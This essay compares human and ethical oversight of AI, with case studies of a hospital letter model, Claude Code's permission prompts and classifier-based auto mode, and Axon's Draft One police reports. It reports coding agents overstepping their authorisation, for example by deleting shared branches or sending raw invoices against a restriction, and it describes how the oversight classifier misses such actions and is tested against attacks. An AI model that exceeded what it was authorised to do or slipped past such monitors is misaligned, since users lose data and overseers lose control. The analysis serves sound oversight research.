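# Human oversight and ethical oversight of large language models

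## What the two kinds of oversight are and how they differ

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, based on patterns in a very large body of writing. Hospitals, police forces, employers and software companies now use these models for work that affects other people, and two kinds of oversight have developed. In human oversight, people monitor a model while it is in use and have the knowledge, authority and means to correct or stop it. In ethical oversight, people outside a project judge whether anyone should build a model, release it or use it for a particular purpose, and on what conditions.

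In a hypothetical hospital, a model drafts discharge letters, the summaries sent to a patient's family doctor when the patient leaves. The model uses the ward notes to list the diagnosis, the drugs and the follow-up appointments. A hospital doctor checks, corrects and signs each draft. Some months earlier, a committee of clinicians, a lawyer and two former patients approved the model's use on the condition that patients know about it and that no letter is sent without a signature. The doctor can notice that a draft gives ten times the right dose of a blood thinner, but she can't decide whether the notes of psychiatric patients belong in the system. The committee makes that decision, but its members will never see the draft with the wrong dose.

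### Gates, switches and limits

People who write about human oversight usually place a person "in the loop" or "on the loop", but they use the phrases loosely. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, object that "in the loop" covers both an annotator who labels training examples and a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation. They instead define the terms by the person's causal role. A human in the loop must contribute before the process can produce an output, which Baum and Laux compare to a gate. A human on the loop can prevent, change or override an output that would otherwise appear without them, which they compare to a switch. For example, if a system drafts letters for a doctor to review, she is in the loop if the letters wait until she returns from lunch, and on the loop if the system sends them unless she intervenes.

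An older scale of automation, which ranks systems by how much authority the machine has, puts a computer that acts once a human approves just one level below a computer that acts unless a human objects in time. Baum and Laux think the two differ in kind, and the discharge letters show why. A distracted doctor who must approve each letter delays the letters, or signs them without reading, which is a different failure. If the letters go out unless she objects, every error gets through while she is distracted, and she sees no sign of this in her daily work.

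People on the loop can also act at different times. A doctor might watch the letters as they go out, or read a sample of last week's letters every Monday. By Monday she can no longer stop a bad letter, but she can change the template to improve later ones. The distinction depends on whether the letters have already been sent, not on how many days have passed. If the hospital holds all its letters until the Monday review is over, the reviewer can still stop any of them, and Baum and Laux count that as real-time supervision with a delay.

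Anticipatory oversight is a third form, in which people set and revise limits on what a system may do instead of judging each act. The hospital might bar the model from writing letters about children, or from suggesting any change of drug, and the limit would hold without anyone watching the model draft. Every design choice limits what a system does later, so Baum and Laux give three marks that separate anticipatory oversight from ordinary design: the limits apply to a system already in service, they fit one particular setting, and people can inspect the results and revise the limits. They put most weight on revision. Both the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it under its own authority (here the hospital), can set such limits. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses the phrase "over the loop" for people who set objectives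 and review aggregate performance, which roughly covers the anticipatory limits and the Monday review together.

Baum and Laux define a human overseer as someone whom an organisation has systematically prepared to monitor a system and intervene, and who is in a position to do so, in order to reduce its risks substantially. By this definition, a doctor who provides a required signature on every draft without reading it is a human in the loop but not an overseer. A doctor who checks each draft against the notes does oversee, as a corrector, and signing is a separate role that she also holds. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), has a less strict definition. It requires that at least one human operator monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene if necessary.

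The strict reading is useful in practice because it stops an organisation from counting signatures as oversight. It also shows that a signatory who has to keep the letters moving has a conflict, since she is part of the process she ought to be questioning. To address this, Baum and Laux suggest either having an independent person look at patterns across many decisions or designing the system to show the signatory where her decisions differ from an independent benchmark.

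### What an overseer needs

A person can hold any of these positions and still be ineffective. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the main aim of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that an overseer is effective if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

Causal power means that the overseer can change what the system does or its effects. An overseer lacks this power if the stop button doesn't work or if nobody is allowed to press it. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Client advisers had the formal authority to override it, but the EDPS reports that excessive workloads, insufficient training and unclear guidelines hindered them, and that some local managers discouraged or prohibited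 overrides.

Epistemic access includes knowing how the system generally goes wrong and being able to see the case at hand. A doctor who has only the draft can judge whether it reads well, but she needs the ward notes to judge whether it is true. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) add that the right information has to reach the overseer, and that she has to notice it and interpret it correctly. People can fail at any of these steps without knowing it. In the *Looks Fine to Me* experiment (2026), 36 participants did programming tasks with an agent, a language model connected to tools that plans and carries out steps towards a goal. The agent produced correct work, silent defects or visible failures. Participants who missed the silent defects were often highly confident. They ran generic checks, failed to produce evidence that would have exposed the fault, or misread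 the evidence when they had it.

Self-control is the overseer's command of her own attention and actions, though it also depends a good deal on her employer. Sterz and colleagues worry about jobs so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. In March 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver, according to the investigation, was watching a television show on her phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that her distraction kept her from acting in time, but it also faulted Uber for a design that did too little to ensure her oversight.

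An overseer has fitting intentions if she wants to reduce the risk. Robodebt, an Australian system that ran from 2016 to 2019, compared tax data with the income that welfare recipients had reported and sent out debt notices when the two didn't match. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but many processed them without proper review because internal targets rewarded volume over accuracy. In the EDPS's reading, these employees had the power and understanding to override the system, but management had given them reasons not to.

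Several of the conditions depend on timing. If a doctor discovers a wrong dose after the patient has swallowed it, her knowledge and power come too late to matter. Manheim and Homewood (2025) argue in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* that live supervision is possible only where a person can step in before the harm occurs, and that some systems, such as the electronics that control fuel injection in a car, run too fast for anyone to do so.

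Sterz and colleagues summarise effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. In their account, power, knowledge and self-control are together enough to make a person morally responsible for what happens. If an overseer could not see the error or could not stop it, she was ineffective, and for the same reason it would be unfair to blame her. An organisation that appoints an overseer mainly so that somebody answers for mistakes therefore gets neither safety nor someone it can fairly blame.

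Even a well-placed overseer with time to spare is subject to automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. The overseer stops looking for available information because the machine has already supplied an answer. The EDPS describes an experiment, published in *Radiology* in 2023, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. The radiologists' accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong, even among those with more experience. People have a decent reason to trust a system that is usually right, so this reliance isn't necessarily laziness. *Confirmation bias* (2025), which presents two studies of people judging a model's output, reports that it is hard to give them meaningful help when the model is usually right.

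People also make the opposite mistake of overriding correct outputs. Sterz and colleagues describe the research as mixed overall, since operators do catch a machine's errors in some settings. They also report a proposal from critics of human oversight that institutions should show that people can oversee a given system before relying on them to do it. That order seems right, since the oversight in many of the cases above looked adequate on an organisation chart.

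### Who judges the project

Ethical oversight has a precedent in research ethics. Before a medical or psychological study on people begins, a standing ethics committee, whose members do not run the study, reviews the plan. The committee weighs the risks to participants against the expected benefit and asks whether participants can give informed consent. It can approve the plan, demand changes or refuse it. Some companies have borrowed parts of this arrangement and have a panel or office review a proposed product before release. The value of the review depends heavily on whether it can stop a project (binding review) or only produce a recommendation that the people under review, or their bosses, can overrule (advisory review).

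The 2020 grading of school students in England shows how little the weaker sort of oversight can achieve. Ofqual, the exams regulator, used an algorithm to standardise grades based on each school's past results, and about 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm. When the Royal Statistical Society offered to help with a review, Ofqual asked it to sign non-disclosure agreements. The EDPS treats this as a failure of human oversight. It seems at least as much a failure of ethical oversight, because the whole scheme needed outside review, and checking individual grades carefully would not have replaced that.

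Approval can also become outdated when people use a system differently, even if the system itself hasn't changed. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a self-driving car whose safety plan assumes that someone inside can take over. The plan no longer works if the owner starts using the car to transport children. In the hospital, staff might start answering patients' emails with the model that the committee approved for letters. Follow-up reviews are meant to catch such changes by checking whether a project still matches what the committee approved.

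Writers in this area use the terms differently, so readers have to check which activity each one means. *Beyond Procedural Compliance* (2025) counts the ability to recognise when a situation calls for ethical judgement as part of human oversight, and Gaube and colleagues list judgements about justice and fairness among an overseer's tasks. Manheim and Homewood instead reserve "control" for operational measures before or during use, and apply "oversight" to governance and to review after the fact. By their definitions, the doctor who signs the letters is exercising control, and the committee is exercising oversight. They also cite research on company boards which found that some definitions treat "control", "monitoring" and "oversight" as interchangeable.

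Human oversight and ethical oversight both involve technical and moral questions, so that distinction does not separate them. For example, a doctor reviewing a draft letter might strike out the word "non-compliant" because the patient could not afford her tablets. Even if every fact in the letter is correct, the doctor is making a moral judgement about a single output. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) treats unfair outputs, as well as inaccurate ones, as things an overseer should detect. The committee responsible for ethical oversight, in turn, needs technical evidence about how often the model gets a dose wrong to make sensible decisions.

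The two kinds of oversight differ in what people judge, when they judge it, who they are and what they can do about it. The doctor is a member of staff who works with the system. She judges one letter while the system is running, and she can correct the letter or hold it back. The committee judges a use of the model, before that use begins and at later reviews. Its members do not run the project, and they can refuse or withdraw permission, or attach conditions to it. The two kinds overlap, especially in anticipatory oversight. Gaube and colleagues class a radiology governance committee's decision to limit an AI tool to certain patient groups as human oversight. If the committee could also end the tool's use altogether, and its members were independent of the project, it would be doing ethical oversight as well.

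### Three awkward cases

A first example is an employee of a chatbot company who reads conversations that a filter has flagged for signs of self-harm or abuse. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), a report on a 2025 research seminar, describes a similar idea for AI in psychotherapy, a control room from which staff could oversee conversations between patients and the AI and intervene in them. The employee's criteria are entirely moral, but she judges single conversations in a running service, so her work is human oversight, provided that she can cut off a conversation, suspend an account or call for help. If she only labels chats for a future training run, she is supplying data. She also sees only the conversations that the filter flags. If it flags 60 per cent of harmful conversations and she recognises 90 per cent of those, together they catch 54 per cent.

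A board that votes on whether to release a new model is doing ethical oversight if its members do not run the project and can refuse the release, or set conditions on it, because of what the model might do to others. If the board is made up of the project's own managers, it is making an ordinary management decision, however conscientious its members are. Neither board oversees the model in operation by voting, because its members do not watch the outputs. If the board later reviewed incident reports and had the power to withdraw the model, that would be a follow-up review.

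The hardest case to classify is the doctor who refuses to use a tool that the committee has approved, and it depends on her reasons. She may set aside the draft for one patient because the ward notes are muddled and she does not trust a draft based on them, which is human oversight. Or she may write all her letters herself because she believes that no machine should write about the sick. She is then making the sort of judgement that the committee makes, but without its mandate, and the hospital continues to use the tool. This is conscientious objection, which is neither human oversight nor ethical oversight. It would still be useful evidence for a follow-up review, particularly if several of her colleagues felt the same way.

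### Why rare errors are hard to catch

Two numbers describe how well an overseer separates good outputs from bad ones. The catch rate is the share of bad outputs that she stops, and the false alarm rate is the share of good outputs that she stops. Langer, Baum and Schlicker use signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that studies how people pick out a signal from background noise. The theory distinguishes a person's sensitivity, her ability to tell bad from good, from her response bias, how readily she raises the alarm.

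Some invented figures show the difficulty. Suppose that the hospital's model drafts 10,000 letters a year and that 100 of them contain a dangerous error. The doctors have a catch rate of 80 per cent and a false alarm rate of 5 per cent. They stop 80 of the bad letters and 495 of the 9,900 good ones, so roughly one stop in seven finds a real error. Then the provider improves the model, and only 10 letters a year are dangerous. At the same rates the doctors stop 8 bad letters and about 500 good ones, which means that only about one stop in 63 finds anything. In general, if *p* is the share of bad outputs, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false alarm rate, the share of stops that find a real error is

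*cp* / (*cp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

As errors become rarer, this share falls towards zero, unless the false alarm rate falls too.

Doctors who raise sixty false alarms in a row will probably start raising fewer alarms, and so catch a smaller share of the real errors. In the standard version of the theory, which assumes two bell curves of equal width, doctors who keep the same sensitivity but cut their false alarm rate from 5 per cent to 1 per cent catch about 56 per cent of errors instead of 80 per cent. Patients are still safer with the better model, because four or five dangerous letters get out each year instead of 20, even though the human check on the remaining errors is weaker.

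It has also become very hard to measure. A doctor who signs 500 letters a year would meet one dangerous draft about every two years. Nobody could tell from her ordinary work whether she catches 80 per cent of such drafts or 20 per cent, and if she signed everything unread she would still be right 99.9 per cent of the time. The hospital could find out by planting known errors in the drafts and counting how many she stops, but this takes time and tact. Regulators face the same choice. Langer, Lazar and Baum, in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, contrast checklists, which are simple but may be ineffective, with empirical tests, which take a lot of resources because people oversee AI systems in so many different settings. The choice matters legally in the EU because Article 14 of the AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems.

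### Questions to put to each case

Manheim and Homewood want organisations to write down, for every safeguard, which risk it addresses, how people are involved, what has to be true for it to work and how it can fail. They insist that the mere presence of a human in the loop does not demonstrate meaningful supervision. A shorter set of questions is enough to compare a police officer signing a report with a university committee reading a research plan:

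- What do people judge: one output, one action, or a whole project?
- When do they judge it, and can they still prevent the harm at that point?
- Who are they, and do they have a stake in the work going ahead?
- What can they see, and what does a filter, a summary or a deadline keep from them?
- What can they do, and who can overrule them?
- How would anyone notice that the oversight had failed, short of somebody getting hurt?

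## Approving a coding agent's actions one at a time

Claude Code is a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. A developer describes a job, such as fixing a bug, and the agent reads and edits the project's files and runs shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. A shell command can run a harmless test or wipe a company's database. Anthropic's March 2026 article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked the agent to clean up old branches, the parallel versions of a program that developers keep while they work. The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the copies on one laptop.

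In the program's Manual mode, a person has to approve most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In an example from Anthropic's documentation, the user sees a short description ("Run the test suite") and the command itself (`npm test`). The user can approve the command once, approve it and skip the question for similar commands in future, approve it and hand later decisions to an automated check, or refuse, with an optional comment telling the agent what to do instead. The user is in the loop because the command waits for an answer, and each decision concerns one action just before it takes effect.

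### How users remove the decision

When a user chooses not to be asked again about a command, the program saves an allow-rule and runs matching commands in that project without a prompt, including in later sessions. A rule for one test command gives up little control, but a rule for every command that starts with `python` gives up nearly all of it, because a Python script can delete files or send them to a stranger. Bypass mode removes almost every prompt, and Anthropic recommends it only in isolated environments where the agent can't cause damage.

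Many people use these shortcuts. By June, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow-rule for shell commands, according to Anthropic's August announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Five per cent allow any shell command and another 43 per cent have rules for languages such as Python, though Anthropic doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with a rule. A quarter of interactive sessions start in bypass mode. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) looked at 290 reports of agents harming people's files and found that automatic approval played a part in 80. Users accepted the risk because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session.

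Anthropic reports that users who still see prompts approve 97 per cent of them, compared with the 93 per cent it reported in March, and suggests that many click by reflex. It calls this approval fatigue, a decline in attention after many routine requests. The approval rate alone can't show that users are inattentive, since a careful reviewer would also approve nearly every request if few were dangerous.

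### Why users reject plans more often

In plan mode, the agent studies the project and proposes changes in writing before it edits any source code. The user can then approve the plan or send it back with instructions. Users reject 39 per cent of these plans but only 3 per cent of single actions, though the two figures measure partly different things. A developer who prefers a different database sends the plan back, and that counts as a rejection even if the plan was safe. Developers have less reason to reject a single action such as running a test, because refusing it would usually achieve nothing.

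Plans are probably also easier to judge, because developers know what they want to build and a plan describes it in ordinary language. A command prompt shows an instruction, and the user has to work out its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found uninformative prompts in 31 of its reports, such as a request to run `python3 setup.py`. That request looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code is in the file. Prompts also come dozens or hundreds of times a day, often in the middle of other work, whereas a plan comes before the editing starts, when it is easy to change course.

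In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested how much the content of a prompt matters. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file called `report.csv`, then asks permission to send it to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are allowed, so nothing in the final request looks wrong.

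The researchers divided 80 volunteers among four prompt designs and gave each person 12 requests, half of them unsafe. People who saw an ordinary prompt approved 55.0 per cent of the unsafe requests. Those who saw the exact details of the action approved 43.3 per cent, and those who also saw the user's original restriction and a log of earlier steps approved 32.5 per cent. The fourth design presented the same facts as the log but linked them to the consequence of the action, and people approved 24.2 per cent. The improvement over the plain log could be due to chance, but the overall trend suggests that many approvals come from missing information as well as inattention. The median decision took 33 seconds with the fourth design and 16 with the ordinary prompt, so 100 prompts a day would take about 55 minutes instead of 27.

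People who examine a plan can still follow the agent's lead. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised trial, run at Anthropic, in which 50 professional analysts each used a coding agent to study a data set and make a policy recommendation. At four points in the analysis, the agent favoured one of two defensible options, chosen at random. The analysts chose the agent's option 86 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. When they justified their choices, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments, and only 15 per cent mentioned the agent in any answer. A 39 per cent rejection rate is therefore weak evidence of independent judgement about the remaining 61 per cent. The trial doesn't show that people miss dangerous plans, because none of the analysts' choices was an error.

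### An automated check in place of the person

Anthropic's alternative to the prompt is auto mode, in which a second language model, the classifier, decides whether an action may go ahead. In the March version, the agent could read files and edit those inside the project folder without any check, partly because developers can inspect and reverse such edits later. Shell commands, web requests and actions outside the folder went to the classifier unless a narrow allow-rule already covered them. Auto mode suspends broad allow-rules, such as one that allows every command starting with `python`.

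The classifier works in two stages. A quick yes-or-no filter flags anything doubtful, and the model then reasons at greater length about only the flagged actions. Anthropic tested the first stage on 10,000 real actions by agents working for its own employees, and it wrongly flagged 8.5 per cent of them. The second stage cut these false alarms to 0.4 per cent, but on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user had authorised, it raised the share missed from 6.6 per cent to 17 per cent.

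The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the descriptions attached to its commands. Anthropic removes these so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified an action as dangerous but treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a request to clean up some proposed changes doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history on the shared server.

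### One dangerous command in each session

To measure how many dangerous commands people catch, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what the testers believed was a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the command did no damage.

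The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 per cent. The automated check blocked 937 of them, or 89.0 per cent. Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that the testers approved and allowed 6 that they refused. Both therefore rejected 137 commands and allowed 110.

| | People refused | People approved | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
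| Check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If a company used both safeguards and stopped a command whenever the person rejected it or the check flagged it, the two together would catch 943 commands, or 89.6 per cent. Adding human review to the check raises the catch rate by little more than half a percentage point, and it requires a person to read every prompt in every session.

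The dangerous commands that the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people to catch as well. People caught 137 of the 937 commands that the classifier blocked (14.6 per cent) but only 6 of the 116 that it missed (5.2 per cent). If people and the classifier had failed independently, people would have caught about 16 of those 116. With only 6 catches, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from about 2 to 11 per cent.

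Testers also did worse as sessions went on. They refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early on and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. This is the most direct evidence of approval fatigue in the announcement, though Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor chose the position of the planted command at random. If the position wasn't random, the testers who reached 50 prompts might have been people who approve things quickly.

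Fatigue within the session can't be the main explanation for the low catch rate. The testers approved about 83 of every 100 dangerous commands early on, and about 12 more per 100 after a long run of prompts. Some may already have had a habit of clicking yes. Others may have read the commands without understanding them, in which case shorter sessions would do little to help. Anthropic doesn't report how much programming the testers knew.

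### Objections to the study

Anthropic tested its own product and published the results in an announcement that also promotes auto mode as a way to get more work done. The announcement gives the main counts but not the list of commands, and a list of dangers that the classifier already handled well would make it look better than it is. The 52 real cases from March, which also come from Anthropic, offer a partial comparison. The check caught 83 per cent of them, not far below the 89 per cent in the test. Outsiders have done some adversarial testing. After Anthropic strengthened the check against attacks devised by the safety company Apollo Research, its miss rate on those attacks fell from 12 to 7 per cent.

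The testers also weren't working on their own code. Developers would probably look harder at a command that deletes their own project, and would know which folder holds the only copy of something important. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than a developer at the end of the week. It's hard to say which effect is larger. To match the check, though, people would have to catch dangerous commands at about six and a half times the testers' rate.

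Each tester saw only one planted command, so the study can't distinguish a few excellent reviewers from a majority who approve everything. One developer in ten might catch almost every danger, in which case a company would do well to find those developers and give them the risky work. To find out, a researcher would have to plant several commands for each person, but that would change the task, because people who have seen one danger start to look for the next. Participants in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues did see several unsafe requests each. Half of all the requests were unsafe, and people with the ordinary prompt refused 45 per cent of the unsafe ones, more than three times the rate among Anthropic's testers. The participants and requests also differed between the studies, but the gap is consistent with people looking harder when danger is common. Danger is rare in real coding,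 so Anthropic's design is more realistic in that respect.

The most serious gap in the announcement is that it doesn't report how many harmless requests the testers or the check refused. A check that blocked every command would have scored 100 per cent in this experiment. Hossain and colleagues found that participants with the ordinary prompt refused 8.3 per cent of the harmless requests, and those with the most effective prompt refused 14.2 per cent, so some of their extra caution was misplaced.

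The best available false alarm rate for the automated check is the 0.4 per cent from March, which comes from an earlier version and a different set of actions. Suppose, for illustration, that one action in 1,000 is dangerous and that the check catches 89 per cent of dangerous actions with that false alarm rate. About 18 per cent of its blocks would then be correct. If people catch 13.6 per cent and refuse 3 per cent of all requests, as Claude Code's users do, about one refusal in 220 would stop a real danger. Users refuse requests for many reasons besides danger, so the low rate doesn't show poor judgement. But the comparison suggests that the check's advantage doesn't come simply from blocking more.

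In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, a team at Gusto, an Anthropic customer, reports that about 10 per cent of its session transcripts since mid-May 2026 included a block. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the check is useful, but the figure would be the same if most of the blocks were mistakes, so it means little without some judgement of whether they were right. A mistaken block is at least less disruptive than it would be in Manual mode, because the agent receives the reason and usually tries another route, and the user may never need to step in.

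### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. From May to June 2026, it collected sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm and, separately, for how explicitly the user had requested the action. At a severity of 7 or more, which includes deleting rows from a live database, 6.3 per cent of the manually approved sessions contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of the auto mode sessions. Anthropic reports a gap at every level of severity that it tested.

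These were developers' own projects, which answers one objection to the experiment, but the comparison has other weaknesses. Users chose their mode, and those who chose manual approval may have done so because their work was riskier. The percentages also cover only sessions that the safety systems flagged. If the systems flagged 1,000 of 100,000 manual sessions and 3,000 of 100,000 automatic ones, the published percentages would mean 63 seriously harmful sessions with manual approval and 72 with auto mode. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in each mode, so outsiders can't rule this out. A model graded the sessions, and the announcement doesn't check its grades against human ones. The result is consistent with the experiment, but I wouldn't put much weight on the exact ratio.

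### After the check became the default

On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the starting mode for new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans, except for users who had already set a different default, according to Hall's *PSA* (2026). By 12 November, it was the built-in starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Some sessions still start in Manual mode, including those of organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US law on health data.

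The change moves much of the human work from judging actions to setting limits in advance, which is anticipatory oversight. Anthropic writes the default rules, which block actions such as mass deletion in cloud storage, changes to live systems and sending sensitive data outside the project. Developers can name the servers and storage they trust, and administrators can add entries that developers can't remove. However, Anthropic warns in its documentation that a developer's exception can override an organisation's ordinary block rule. An administrator who wants a firm limit has to use a deny rule, which the program applies before the action reaches the classifier.

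Users can also set limits in conversation, for instance by telling the agent not to publish its changes. The classifier then blocks matching actions. Anthropic warns that the limit can be lost when the program shortens a long conversation to save space, so here too a guarantee requires a deny rule.

A person still makes some decisions in auto mode. A user can write an "ask" rule, which forces a prompt for a chosen type of command. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the prompts come back. Users can also review recently blocked actions and let the agent retry one.

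In the experiment, testers approved 800 of the 937 dangerous commands that the check blocked, or about 85 per cent. If users did the same when a blocked command came back to them, they would let through most of the dangers that the check had found. They may well do better, because a prompt that follows several blocks is unusual and gives them a reason to look closely. Anthropic's announcement has no figures on how users respond to these prompts, although this matters more to the new arrangement than how they handle routine ones.

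In a 22 October update, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. The change affects many people who don't write software, but Anthropic notes that the published safety figures cover only Claude Code.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people with no professional software background, who are closer to this wider group. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as spending money and sending messages, 7 of which went beyond the assigned task. Some participants approved each action themselves, some relied on an automated reviewer, and some wrote standing rules in advance. Yan's figures imply that people who approved each action blocked about 60 per cent of those that went beyond the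 task, compared with about 54 per cent for the automated reviewer and 40 per cent for the standing rules. The reviewer was not Anthropic's, and 18 prompts leave little time for fatigue, but the result is a reason to doubt that an automated check beats people in every setting.

The standing rules did badly because participants put off most decisions until a prompt appeared, which bears on auto mode too. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each type of action, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When asked, they approved most of the excessive actions. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead under standing rules, participants approved 133 and only 15 ran automatically.

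Anthropic still advises users to review the agent's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. Its documentation says that auto mode doesn't guarantee safety and shouldn't replace review of sensitive operations. In March, Anthropic conceded that for someone who carefully reads every command, switching to auto mode is arguably a step backwards. A team that follows this advice might write an "ask" rule for every command that changes its live database, and keep such rules few enough that people still read each prompt. It would also need a reviewer who understands the commands, and developers who rarely review commands may get out of practice.

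## Police officers who sign reports drafted by a model

Axon Enterprise, an American company that sells body cameras, also makes Draft One, a program that writes first drafts of police reports from the cameras' audio. Prosecutors use police reports when they decide whether to charge someone, and judges and juries may use them months later to work out what happened, so an error can do serious harm. The officer has to sign the report, which makes her the human in the loop. She has an advantage over a developer who approves shell commands all day, because she was usually at the scene and remembers some of what happened.

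### From recording to signature

According to Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), an officer can ask for a draft five minutes after she stops recording. By then the camera has uploaded the audio and software has transcribed it. She enters the type of incident, the severity of any charge and whether she made an arrest, then chooses a length, from about 200 to 800 words. She can add details by speaking or typing. A language model turns the transcript and her entries into a narrative that she can insert into her report or discard. *No Man's Hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024) identifies the model as OpenAI's GPT-4.

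The model doesn't use the video. If a man silently drops a bag behind a parked car, the draft leaves it out unless somebody mentions it. Axon therefore advises officers to describe aloud what they see. The officer then corrects the draft, adds what is missing and types her name under a statement. In the default wording, she confirms that she has reviewed the report in detail, that it matches her recollection and that she is willing to testify to its accuracy. She then pastes the text into her report or submits it to a supervisor, depending on the department's records system.

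An officer can check the draft against her memory, the transcript and the recording, but some users can't play the recording. When an administrator creates a new role in Axon's evidence system, people in that role can read transcripts and generate drafts, but by default they can't watch the video or hear the audio. If the software transcribes "I didn't hit him" as "I did hit him", the draft and the transcript will agree, and an officer with those settings can catch the error only from memory.

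### Features meant to make officers read

Axon offers several features to stop officers from signing drafts unread, and departments can switch some of them off.

| Feature | What the officer has to do | Can the department switch it off? |
|---|---|---|
| Placeholders | Fill in or delete each bracketed gap | The guide lists no such setting |
| Planted errors | Remove absurd sentences | Yes, it is optional |
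| Minimum edits | Change 10, 20, 30 or 40 per cent of the words | Yes, or turn it into a reminder |
| Blocked report types | Write certain reports without Draft One | Yes, though felonies and arrests start out blocked |
| Signed statement | Type her name before copying or submitting the text | The guide lists no such setting, but the department can reword the statement |

Bracketed placeholders mark where the audio lacked a necessary detail, and the program rejects a report that still contains one. They draw the officer's attention to what the model left out, but no brackets mark details that the model made up.

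The planted errors are deliberately silly. One of Axon's examples is a sentence about a spy network of highly trained squirrels. These errors prevent an officer from submitting a report she hasn't read at all, but she can still get through by skimming for absurd sentences. The program could measure attention by recording how many planted errors each officer missed at first, but the audit entries in Axon's guide don't include that number.

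Absurd errors in a drafted report are easier to notice than plausible ones. In Heber City, Utah, a draft stated that an officer had turned into a frog, because *The Princess and the Frog* was playing in the background. The officer editing the report noticed, according to Sims in *That time when an AI police report hallucinated an officer turning into a frog*. In an Australian test on a past case, Draft One stated that someone with a hidden firearm had previously threatened a woman's life, but on the recording the woman had said that there were no threats. Fradella and White (2026), in *AI is writing police reports, but studies find it doesn’t save time*, report that the officer who reviewed the footage caught the mistake. Anyone would notice the frog, but the invented threat reads like an ordinary sentence in a police report, and a reader could find it only by knowing or checking what the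 woman had said. Both errors became public because somebody caught them, so they don't show how many others went unnoticed.

The minimum-edit rule counts changes whether or not they correct anything. At the 10 per cent setting, an officer with a 400-word draft has to change 40 words. Deleting words, moving them and filling in placeholders all count, but removing planted errors doesn't. She could meet the minimum by cutting one harmless paragraph and still leave the invented threat in place. At 40 per cent, she would have to change 160 words even if the draft were accurate, and might introduce errors of her own.

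In the version for departments that use another company's records system, an officer can also copy part of the draft without signing. She can copy up to 250 characters at a time, and the program asks for her signature only once she has copied half the text this way.

The default block on felony and arrest reports is a form of anticipatory oversight, but it depends on what the officer enters, so she could get a draft by changing her answers. The audit trail records those answers, and a supervisor who checked it could see that the program had blocked a felony report and then accepted the same incident as a misdemeanour. Software faults can also defeat the safeguards. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2025), a digital-rights group that opposes the use of AI for police reports, found that Axon had told the police in Frederick, Colorado, about a bug that let officers bypass the safeguards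 on at least three occasions.

### Time and accuracy

Axon promotes Draft One as a way to save time, but reading its drafts carefully uses up some of the time saved. In 2024, Adams and colleagues ran a randomised trial with patrol officers in Manchester, New Hampshire. They assigned 42 officers to Draft One and 43 to their usual methods, and timed 755 reports from opening to submission. The Draft One group took about 30 minutes less per report on average, but a few extremely long reports made this estimate very uncertain. The published figures are compatible with anything from 107 minutes saved to 48 minutes lost.

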